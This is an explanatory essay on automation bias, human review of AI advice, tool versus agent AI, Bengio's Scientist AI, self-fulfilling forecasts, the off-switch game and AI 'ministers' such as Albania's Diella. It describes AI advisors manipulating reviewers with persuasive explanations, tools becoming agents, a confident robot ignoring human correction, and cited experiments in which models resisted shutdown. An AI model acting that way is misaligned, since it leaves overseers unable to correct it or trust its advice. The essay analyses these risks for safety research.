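In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) put 9,000 adults in nine countries in a position similar to that of the hurried reviewer, asking them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person looked at ten partly hidden planes and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

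People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the plane.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, shows up when people accept bad advice they could have caught. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier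 rounds, anyone who looked carefully could work out the answer. When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, members of the public switched to it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%.

The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both differences, so military training may have helped, but they can't prove that it did. The public also took the test three years before the cadets.

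It is doubtful that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, as the same experiment seems to show. That rate would make distrust of machines a bigger problem than trust, but it counts anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and an AI advising in 45% of rounds, there should be about 1,580 trials in all. The published count for the public is 1,592, so it must include many people who had the right answer from the start.

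People may also follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But with both sources, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert to bias.

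Selective adherence means that an official who often overrules a machine isn't necessarily a good check on it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that American judges frequently override software recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges hold real as well as formal authority, but they often use it to make the outcome worse.

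### Does a person improve on the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that paired them with an AI. The same researchers later built a self-updating version, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, and used it in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) to cover 420 papers on generative AI.

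Both analyses express differences as a number of standard deviations so they can compare tasks with different scoring systems. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older systems | Generative AI only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

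So advice usually helps the person who receives it, but an office that cared only about the score would on average do better using either the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better. The second finding is less certain. In the 2026 analysis, it depends on 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reached similar results.

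Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same design for detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. The AI was 73% accurate at both. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

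In the hotel task, the advice closed most of the gap between the people and the AI, which suggests that the AI had a lot of real authority even though people gave every final answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor reason to insist on human sign-off where the AI is plainly better. A defender of advisory AI would need another reason, such as protection against an AI with a misaligned objective. These experiments scored teams on set tasks, so they can't show whether a reviewer would notice an advisor pursuing such an objective.

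### What pushes a reviewer towards agreement

Offices often adopt AI advice to save time, and much of the saving comes from people doing less of the work themselves. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war, so each person covered roughly a hundred times as much. Most of that gain would disappear if they checked every target as thoroughly as the larger unit did.

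Fear of blame also puts pressure on officials to accept a machine's advice. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues consistently finds that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. An official who overrides a machine has visibly acted, while one who lets its recommendation stand can say that she followed the system. Office rules can strengthen this incentive. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate, staff who want to override it must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks such rules deserve testing because they might prevent careless overrides. But they also give busy staff a good reason to agree with the algorithm if agreeing takes no paperwork.

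Fear of blame sometimes leads people to override the machine instead. A judge may face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a crime, while few people will hear about a harmless person she kept in jail. This could be one reason judges override recommendations to release more often than their accuracy would justify.

An advisor can also influence a decision by changing what the official thinks about. A judge deciding on a sentence has to weigh the risk of another offence against fairness, the defendant's circumstances and much else. A risk score measures only the first. Green reviews experiments with simulated cases in which judges, law students and members of the public unknowingly gave risk more weight when they saw such a score. A judge could disagree with the score and still give risk more weight because of it.

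### Advice that argues for itself

The AI in the aircraft experiments gave only a bare recommendation, but cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read in the survey that the advisor had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that its testing was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, because people should trust a well-tested system more. But in the experiment, recommendations were right or wrong at random, so the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. A supplier, or an AI allowed to describe its own reliability, could make use of that trust.

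Current language models can also argue for their recommendations, which might help a reviewer by giving her something to check. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from an AI that gave explanations than from one that didn't. But in the older studies that Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions well, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had no connection to how the system worked.

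Both findings could be true. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, she accepts 85 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Counting the wrong ones she rejects, she now makes the correct choice 87 times instead of 75, so an experiment would show an improvement. Yet she also approves three more mistakes. The explanations are worth having if mistakes do little harm, but they may do more harm than good if each wrong approval sends an innocent person to prison.

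The same capability that improves a model's advice could make the problem worse, because a more capable model would be better at finding arguments that this particular reviewer accepts. A fair test would have to count how many bad recommendations she stops with and without the arguments, not just report her average score.

Reviewers also need to keep the ability to disagree. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people lose skill at a task once a machine does it for them, yet the machine's owners still expect them to catch its errors, which can be harder than doing the task. An official who has written a thousand rulings can see what is missing from a draft, but a successor who has only ever approved drafts may not. The combined experiments mostly compare performance on a task and, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, do not establish what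 happens to skills over the longer term.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

The Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. According to Green, this was the first known arrest in the United States to result from a faulty match. The software was strictly advisory, since it only produced a possible identification and police officers decided what to do about it.

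The detective had the easiest chance to prevent the arrest. The match was clearly wrong, and the detective could have looked for other evidence, as in any ordinary investigation, before anyone went to the man's door. The commanding officer could have insisted on that evidence. The department later disciplined both of them. The police chief told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the software hadn't failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation." The companies that supplied the system also blamed the officers.

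The chief had a point, but he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who arrested people on a match alone would arrest 24 innocent people for each correct suspect. Police in London, testing a different system, believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. Even an officer who overrated Detroit's system that much would have expected only 12 of every 100 matches to be right.

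The department's leaders could therefore have prevented this arrest by refusing to buy the system, or by forbidding any arrest that relied on a match without independent evidence. Either decision would have protected everyone the software misidentified, whereas a careful detective could protect only the people in her own cases. This is why Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers. The officers still made a serious mistake, but a department that gives its officers such an unreliable tool should expect one of them to make it.

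### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Green examined 41 laws, policies and official guides that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such rules can be ineffective and even harmful. When a government worries that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, it requires a person to check the results, which reassures the public and lets the agency go ahead. If people can't catch the errors, the algorithm does the same damage it would have done without oversight, but the agency can now blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

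His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

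Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a court has no reason to use one that can't. The court could answer that a score might matter in a borderline case without having mattered in this one. But that answer works only if the judge can tell what she would have decided without the score, and the experiments on risk scores suggest that people are bad at this.

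Green's claim that the vast majority of evidence shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms now looks slightly too strong. People improved on the AI at identifying birds, and most cadets did not follow wrong advice from an AI. Even in the evidence he cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. These successes suggest several ways to design a better review.

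- **Decide first.** Reviewers can write down a provisional answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments worked this way, which may have kept automation bias lower than it would be in an office where staff start from a finished draft.
- **Divide the work.** The machine can handle the parts it does better and leave the rest to people. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better, although this doesn't prove that the division was the cause.
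- **Train reviewers.** The West Point results are encouraging, but training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green supports more research on designs like these but doubts they can be enough, since agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. He also argues that a perfect reviewer could make an unjust system look respectable. With facial recognition, such a reviewer would catch every false match and make the system more accurate, but would not address the objection that police shouldn't be tracking people at all.

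He proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt the system. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that any human review of it works. The public would then have to approve the plan. Some decisions could be mostly or entirely automatic, if the system had proved trustworthy and the decision needed little individual judgement. Others would stay entirely with people. In Detroit, residents would have seen the 96% error rate before the police used the system.

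The proposal depends on the public knowing which systems exist. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) reports that only 5% of the AI systems Dutch public bodies had disclosed to auditors were in the national register. Public approval could also become a formality, as a busy reviewer's approval can. But a town meeting that spends an evening examining one system has a much easier job than an official who must examine hundreds of its recommendations every week.

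### Many small acts of reliance

The same loss of control could happen across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to meet at least some human needs. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

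That dependence could fade in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Most people can buy what they need because others pay for their work. If AI did most of that work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Nobody has to choose this outcome. A firm whose managers check every recommendation may lose business to a faster firm that lets its AI decide. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, so fewer people can check the AI's work later. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for a government to protect human jobs. Meanwhile, shareholders, managers and voters could keep their formal authority.

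*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways this could end. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but have little say over what the economy or the culture produces. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The paper says that either outcome could become impossible to reverse, and that nobody has a concrete plan to prevent it.

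Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this future is unlikely because the people in it hardly fight back. The scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but omits feedback that would slow it down. Historically, new technologies have met organised opposition, and people have had some choice about how to use them. Jedlička argues that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. He illustrates the power of expectations with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

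The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and resist, and argues that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken their ability to do so. This explains why resistance might fail, but gives little detail about who would resist or how. Resistance to government algorithms has sometimes worked. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS accuse people without human intervention, and several American cities and states have restricted or banned police use of facial recognition.

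Both of those systems visibly harmed particular people. A claimant whose wages the state has taken can appeal the decision and sue the agency. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to oppose because most of the steps would look like improvements. Each piece of advice might be good, and each official might be right to accept it, while every year fewer people would be able to manage without such advice.

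## Can an AI be built that only advises?

Following an AI's advice too readily is most dangerous when the AI has a misaligned objective. Officials could be better trained, or the AI could be designed to give advice without pursuing any objective. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2012. Critics reply that an AI of this kind could still manipulate people, or that competition would soon turn it into an agent.

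### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals in line with human ones before anyone switched such a system on. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked a proof that the AI was safe, the chance of disaster would still be above 90%. He argued that complicated plans usually go wrong without feedback, and that nobody could test this one before the world's fate depended on it.

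Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI, which would score the options and leave people to act. His example was Google Maps. The tool would report the best action's likely effects and which other actions scored well. It would work from a fixed set of data. If more data would help, it would report what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could already run this way. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

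Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, because a tool finds the action that scores best but isn't rewarded for getting anyone to take it. Whether he is right depends on how the tool produces its report.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, questioned that step in a reply later the same year. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions, which no player could read. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might not even be able to check how the protein would fold. The program therefore has to shorten its explanation, and its programmers have to give it a rule for choosing which short version to show.

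The obvious rules for choosing which explanation to show users all cause trouble. A program that picks the explanation users like best will flatter them. One that picks the explanation leading to the highest-scoring outcome will mislead them if that works better than the truth. One rewarded for leaving users with accurate beliefs could do well by making self-fulfilling predictions. Under any of these rules, the program searches for effects on a person's mind, so the display step is an optimiser too.

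Google Maps mostly avoids this problem because it shows its answer in a fixed format, a line on a map, and so has no explanations to choose between. But a fixed format works only for answers simple enough to display that way, and people would want a superhuman advisor mainly for more complicated plans. Yudkowsky argued that a safe tool would need much of the same research as a safe agent, not that tools are as dangerous as agents. He also admitted that he couldn't yet say precisely what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions.

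### Why tools become agents

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software doesn't wait for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push AI to act without approval too.

Suppose a trading program needs one second to find a trade and a person needs another second to approve it. However fast the program becomes, each trade still takes at least a second, so the firm can at most double its speed. A rival that removes the person has no such limit. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial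 as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions.

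The proof is about ability, and a government might accept slightly worse advice in return for less risk. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. Even AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. None of these choices requires power over people, so an AI could make many of them while it learned and afterwards only give advice.

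Keeping an AI in an advisory role may be harder than building one to advise. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider every resource its owner has, including the tool itself. The best plan may be to let the AI run things. A minister who asked such a tool how to shorten hospital waiting lists could be advised to let it make the decisions itself. She could refuse, but she would be rejecting the plan the tool rated highest.

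Gwern was right about the demand for agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost any task. The companies are building them because customers want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

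The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn. But this training doesn't prevent a model from acting like an agent. Gwern considered the danger of tool AIs mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, proved good at playing the part of an agent. It had learned this only by predicting text, much of it written by people with goals.

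### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, suggested a different way to avoid a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each would do one kind of task within limits on time and computing power, deliver a result and stop. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any one of them having a long-range goal.

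A health ministry could use such services to plan hospital budgets. One would forecast admissions, another would estimate costs, a third would draft several budgets, and a fourth would check them for mistakes. The drafting service's task would end when it delivered the drafts, so staying in use afterward would not help it do that task. This removes one of the usual reasons to expect an AI to protect itself.

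Limits on a task do not make it advisory, though. A service that pays hospital invoices until midnight and then stops has direct authority for the whole day. A group of services can also form an optimiser with a lasting goal, even if each one runs for only a minute. This happens when a manager program calls the other services, checks the result and tries again until spending falls.

Gwern lists Drexler's report as the opposing view, that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Current products partly fit this view. Companies sell AI by the task, and an AI agent may split a job among several helpers, but the same general-purpose models perform much of this work. Drexler has never dismissed the worry about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the worry's importance is "assumed, not debated". The same post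 argues that anyone who can build a safe, capable AI can probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods. It adds that this is true of every approach to safety, so it is hardly a reason to give up on tools.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current design is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It is the main project of LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

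The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals. A dangerous agent needs all three. Scientist AI, the system it proposes, would be highly intelligent but would only estimate probabilities and have no preference about what happens. Its data and starting assumptions would determine one correct probability for any question, so it would have no room to choose an answer based on the answer's effects.

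Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how this would work.

1. **Label the evidence.** Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. A claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025.
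2. **Explain it.** A component called the Explainer suggests possible reasons for each record, which must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor estimates how probable each one is.
3. **Check the answer before releasing it.** Separate code asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm would be if the answer came out, and how likely it would be if the system stayed silent. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

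The labels are meant to stop the system from copying people. A language model that reads "I must not let them switch me off" learns to produce similar sentences, whereas Scientist AI would learn that a person wrote it and look for the reason. The training also avoids rewarding answers for their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes the flattery of current assistants to that kind of reward, since companies train them to please.

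The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. It groups possible Predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most

C × R

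If one in a billion is dangerous and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and 100 users each have 100 exchanges in which a bad reply could hurt them. To harm them all, the Predictor would have to pass 10,000 bad replies as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup> Predictors would make them all.

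Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The assumption matters, though, because a Predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies through that single error. The formula follows from a few lines of algebra, so the dispute is about whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice, and they suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

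The argument also doesn't account for how people use the system. As the 2025 paper points out, a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The Predictor would only make predictions, but it and the user would together act as an agent. A program that checked each question for danger might catch this, but no design can make users treat the system only as an advisor.

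Nobody appears to have published results from a complete Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists what the labelling step must achieve but leaves a finished method and testing to future work. LawZero has run experiments on existing language models, including one that found the models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale. *AI Safety (2026)* gives the Predictor a modest role even if it works. The Predictor might forecast the consequences of a software update proposed by an AI agent, but both systems would still be subject to independent checks and operational controls.

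### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an AI that only predicts can steer events, because people react to its predictions. Suppose a central bank publishes an AI's forecast of whether a troubled bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is low, most customers stay calm, and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is high, they panic, and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would therefore both be accurate.

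One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A lower score is better. The expected penalty for announcing 5% is

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

and the penalty for announcing 95% is exactly the same. A system scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

An AI scored on accuracy could easily have a reason to prefer the warning to the reassuring forecast. If a warning made a bank run 99% likely, the accurate warning would put the chance at 99%, with an expected penalty of 0.0099. That is about a fifth of the penalty for the reassuring forecast, because a run after the warning is more certain than calm after the reassurance. An optimiser searching for the best accuracy score would therefore issue the warning and cause the run, even if harming the bank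 was not its goal.

The computer scientist Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. In one of their examples, a lender predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They studied organisations that keep retraining a model on data the model has influenced. If people respond weakly enough to the predictions, and some technical conditions hold, the process settles on a model that fits the data it helps to create. In the bank example people respond strongly, so the model's starting prediction will keep proving correct whether it is 5% or 95%.

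Sometimes an AI can't announce an accurate forecast because people react to it. If a forecast of heavy traffic keeps so many drivers at home that the roads are clear, and a forecast of clear roads brings everyone out, whatever the AI announces will probably be wrong. Gwern makes a related point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. When many drivers follow its directions, Google Maps changes the traffic it measures and can make an area's congestion worse.

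Bengio and his colleagues propose several remedies. The first is to keep the effects of forecasts out of training. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of past data, and its developers would not choose between versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. Without that second restriction, a central bank that ran two versions for a year and kept the more accurate one could end up selecting the version whose forecasts caused more panics.

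The 2026 paper tests the idea on a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The AI announces a chance of a rightward step, from 25% to 75%, and that becomes the true chance. A scheming AI could bring the marker to a point ten steps to the right by announcing 75% whenever the marker was short of that point and 25% whenever it was past it, and every forecast would be accurate. A predictor that treated left and right as mirror images couldn't do this, because it would have to steer equally towards the point ten steps to the left. But it could still hold the marker at the starting point, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the outcome having an equally likely counterpart, and a quiet day is not such a counterpart to a bank run.

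Removing the AI's reward for steering events also doesn't settle which forecast it should announce. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That question has a single answer, which the AI can't influence. This works well for an official who keeps the forecast to herself. But if she publishes a 20% chance of a bank run, customers react and the figure no longer applies. The method can also fail if the AI's data rule out the situation it is asked to imagine. A probability that depends on an impossible event is undefined, so the AI could return any number.

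Another remedy uses a second copy of the AI to predict what would happen if the first copy's answer were released. This check would block the 95% warning. But if the central bank publishes a forecast every Friday, a missing one could alarm people enough to start the run by itself. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says situations where it isn't need separate analysis.

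The last remedy is to choose the forecast openly. Ordinary code outside the Predictor would find the forecasts that stay accurate after publication, then pick one by a written rule that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it would announce 5%, a true forecast that saves the bank, and few people would object. An election is harder, because if announcing that either candidate will win would make it happen, the rule would decide the election.

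### A machine that gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead describes an imaginary robot that can act on its objective but has a reason to consult a person first. Its objective is to do what is best according to that person's preferences, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

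Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 75% chance of being worth +4 to her and a 25% chance of being worth −8. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1

If the robot asks and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3

The robot gains 2 by leaving the decision to her. It doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to accept being switched off, because she would switch it off only when that was the better outcome by the robot's own objective.

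Real people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.75 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 8 × e = 3 − 5e

If the person errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 2.5. If she errs 40% of the time, asking is worth 1, the same as acting at once, and above that rate the robot does better by ignoring her. Asking a person who approves everything is also worth 1.

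The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Gain from asking | Error rate above which it ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 3.88 | 3.96 | 0.08 | 2% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

At 99% confidence, the robot would overrule anyone who makes more than two mistakes in a hundred. It would also stop asking even a perfect judge if the time and trouble of each question outweighed a benefit of 0.08. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But if it should be only 75% confident, it skips a question worth 2 rather than 0.08, in the cases where it most needs correcting.

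Designers could try to keep the robot unsure, but to be useful, an assistant has to learn what people want, and learning makes it more certain. Yudkowsky has objected that a machine that has learned all it can will no longer have a reason to defer, even if it drew the wrong lessons. The game also assumes that the robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever they turn out to be, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a language model. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI cites experiments in which current models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task.

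## Why do governments and companies give an AI a formal role?

Researchers can't yet guarantee that a language model will defer to the people it works for. Several governments and companies have given AI systems official positions anyway, though most carry less power than their titles suggest.

### Albania's minister for procurement

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to a government profile in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

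That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella a minister. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes him telling his party that decisions on tenders, the competitions for public contracts, would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella". This would have given software direct authority to choose which companies the state pays.

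A year later, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of Albania's procurement agency told the investigative network BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, so Diella is very unlikely to have been awarding contracts. The government's profile describes its mission as making public services more accessible, digitising documents and bringing AI into important sectors, and does not mention choosing winning bids.

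Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the presidential decrees that put Rama in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister. The court refused on 8 October 2026. It held that the decrees were not general rules it could review and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. In its full reasons, summarised in 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The majority found that the decrees had not put Diella in the cabinet. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have ruled on whether software can be a minister, and they believed it can't.

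Kiko (2026) reported in *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that Rama presented a new procurement system on 17 November 2026. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid. A second system, Gjoni, will work on a range of procurement processes. Rama says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, a change from the original plan.

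The new plan is more cautious, but it leaves unclear who decides. Preparing documents is advisory work if an official then chooses the winner. But Rama also expects the two systems to have "much greater control over the process". A losing company can check the pages afterwards but has no veto.

### Seats in cabinets and boardrooms

In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the boards of federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers considered them and give technical advice.

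In February 2024, IHC, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI called Aiden Insight to its board as an observer, a role that allows it to attend and contribute but not vote. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its national companies, reportedly gave a system called SKAI a voting seat.

| System | What it may decide | Who can overrule it | Status |
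|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Nothing in its own right, according to the Constitutional Court | The officials who hold the legal powers | Its role in procurement is still in development |
| National AI System, UAE | Nothing. It advises the cabinet | The cabinet | Due to join in January 2026 |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna | One board vote, according to reports | The other directors, by outvoting it | Announced in October 2025 |
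| Aiden Insight, IHC | Nothing. It observes and advises | The board | Appointed in February 2024 |

SKAI is the only one of the four with a formal share in decisions, and that share may be small. On an imaginary board of six people and one AI, the AI's vote changes the result only when the people split three to three. If each person voted by tossing a coin, that would happen 20 times in 64, or 31% of the time. Real directors usually agree, so it would happen less often. An AI observer with no vote can turn a 4–2 defeat into a 4–2 victory by persuading two directors. The power of either system depends mostly on how often it changes directors' minds.

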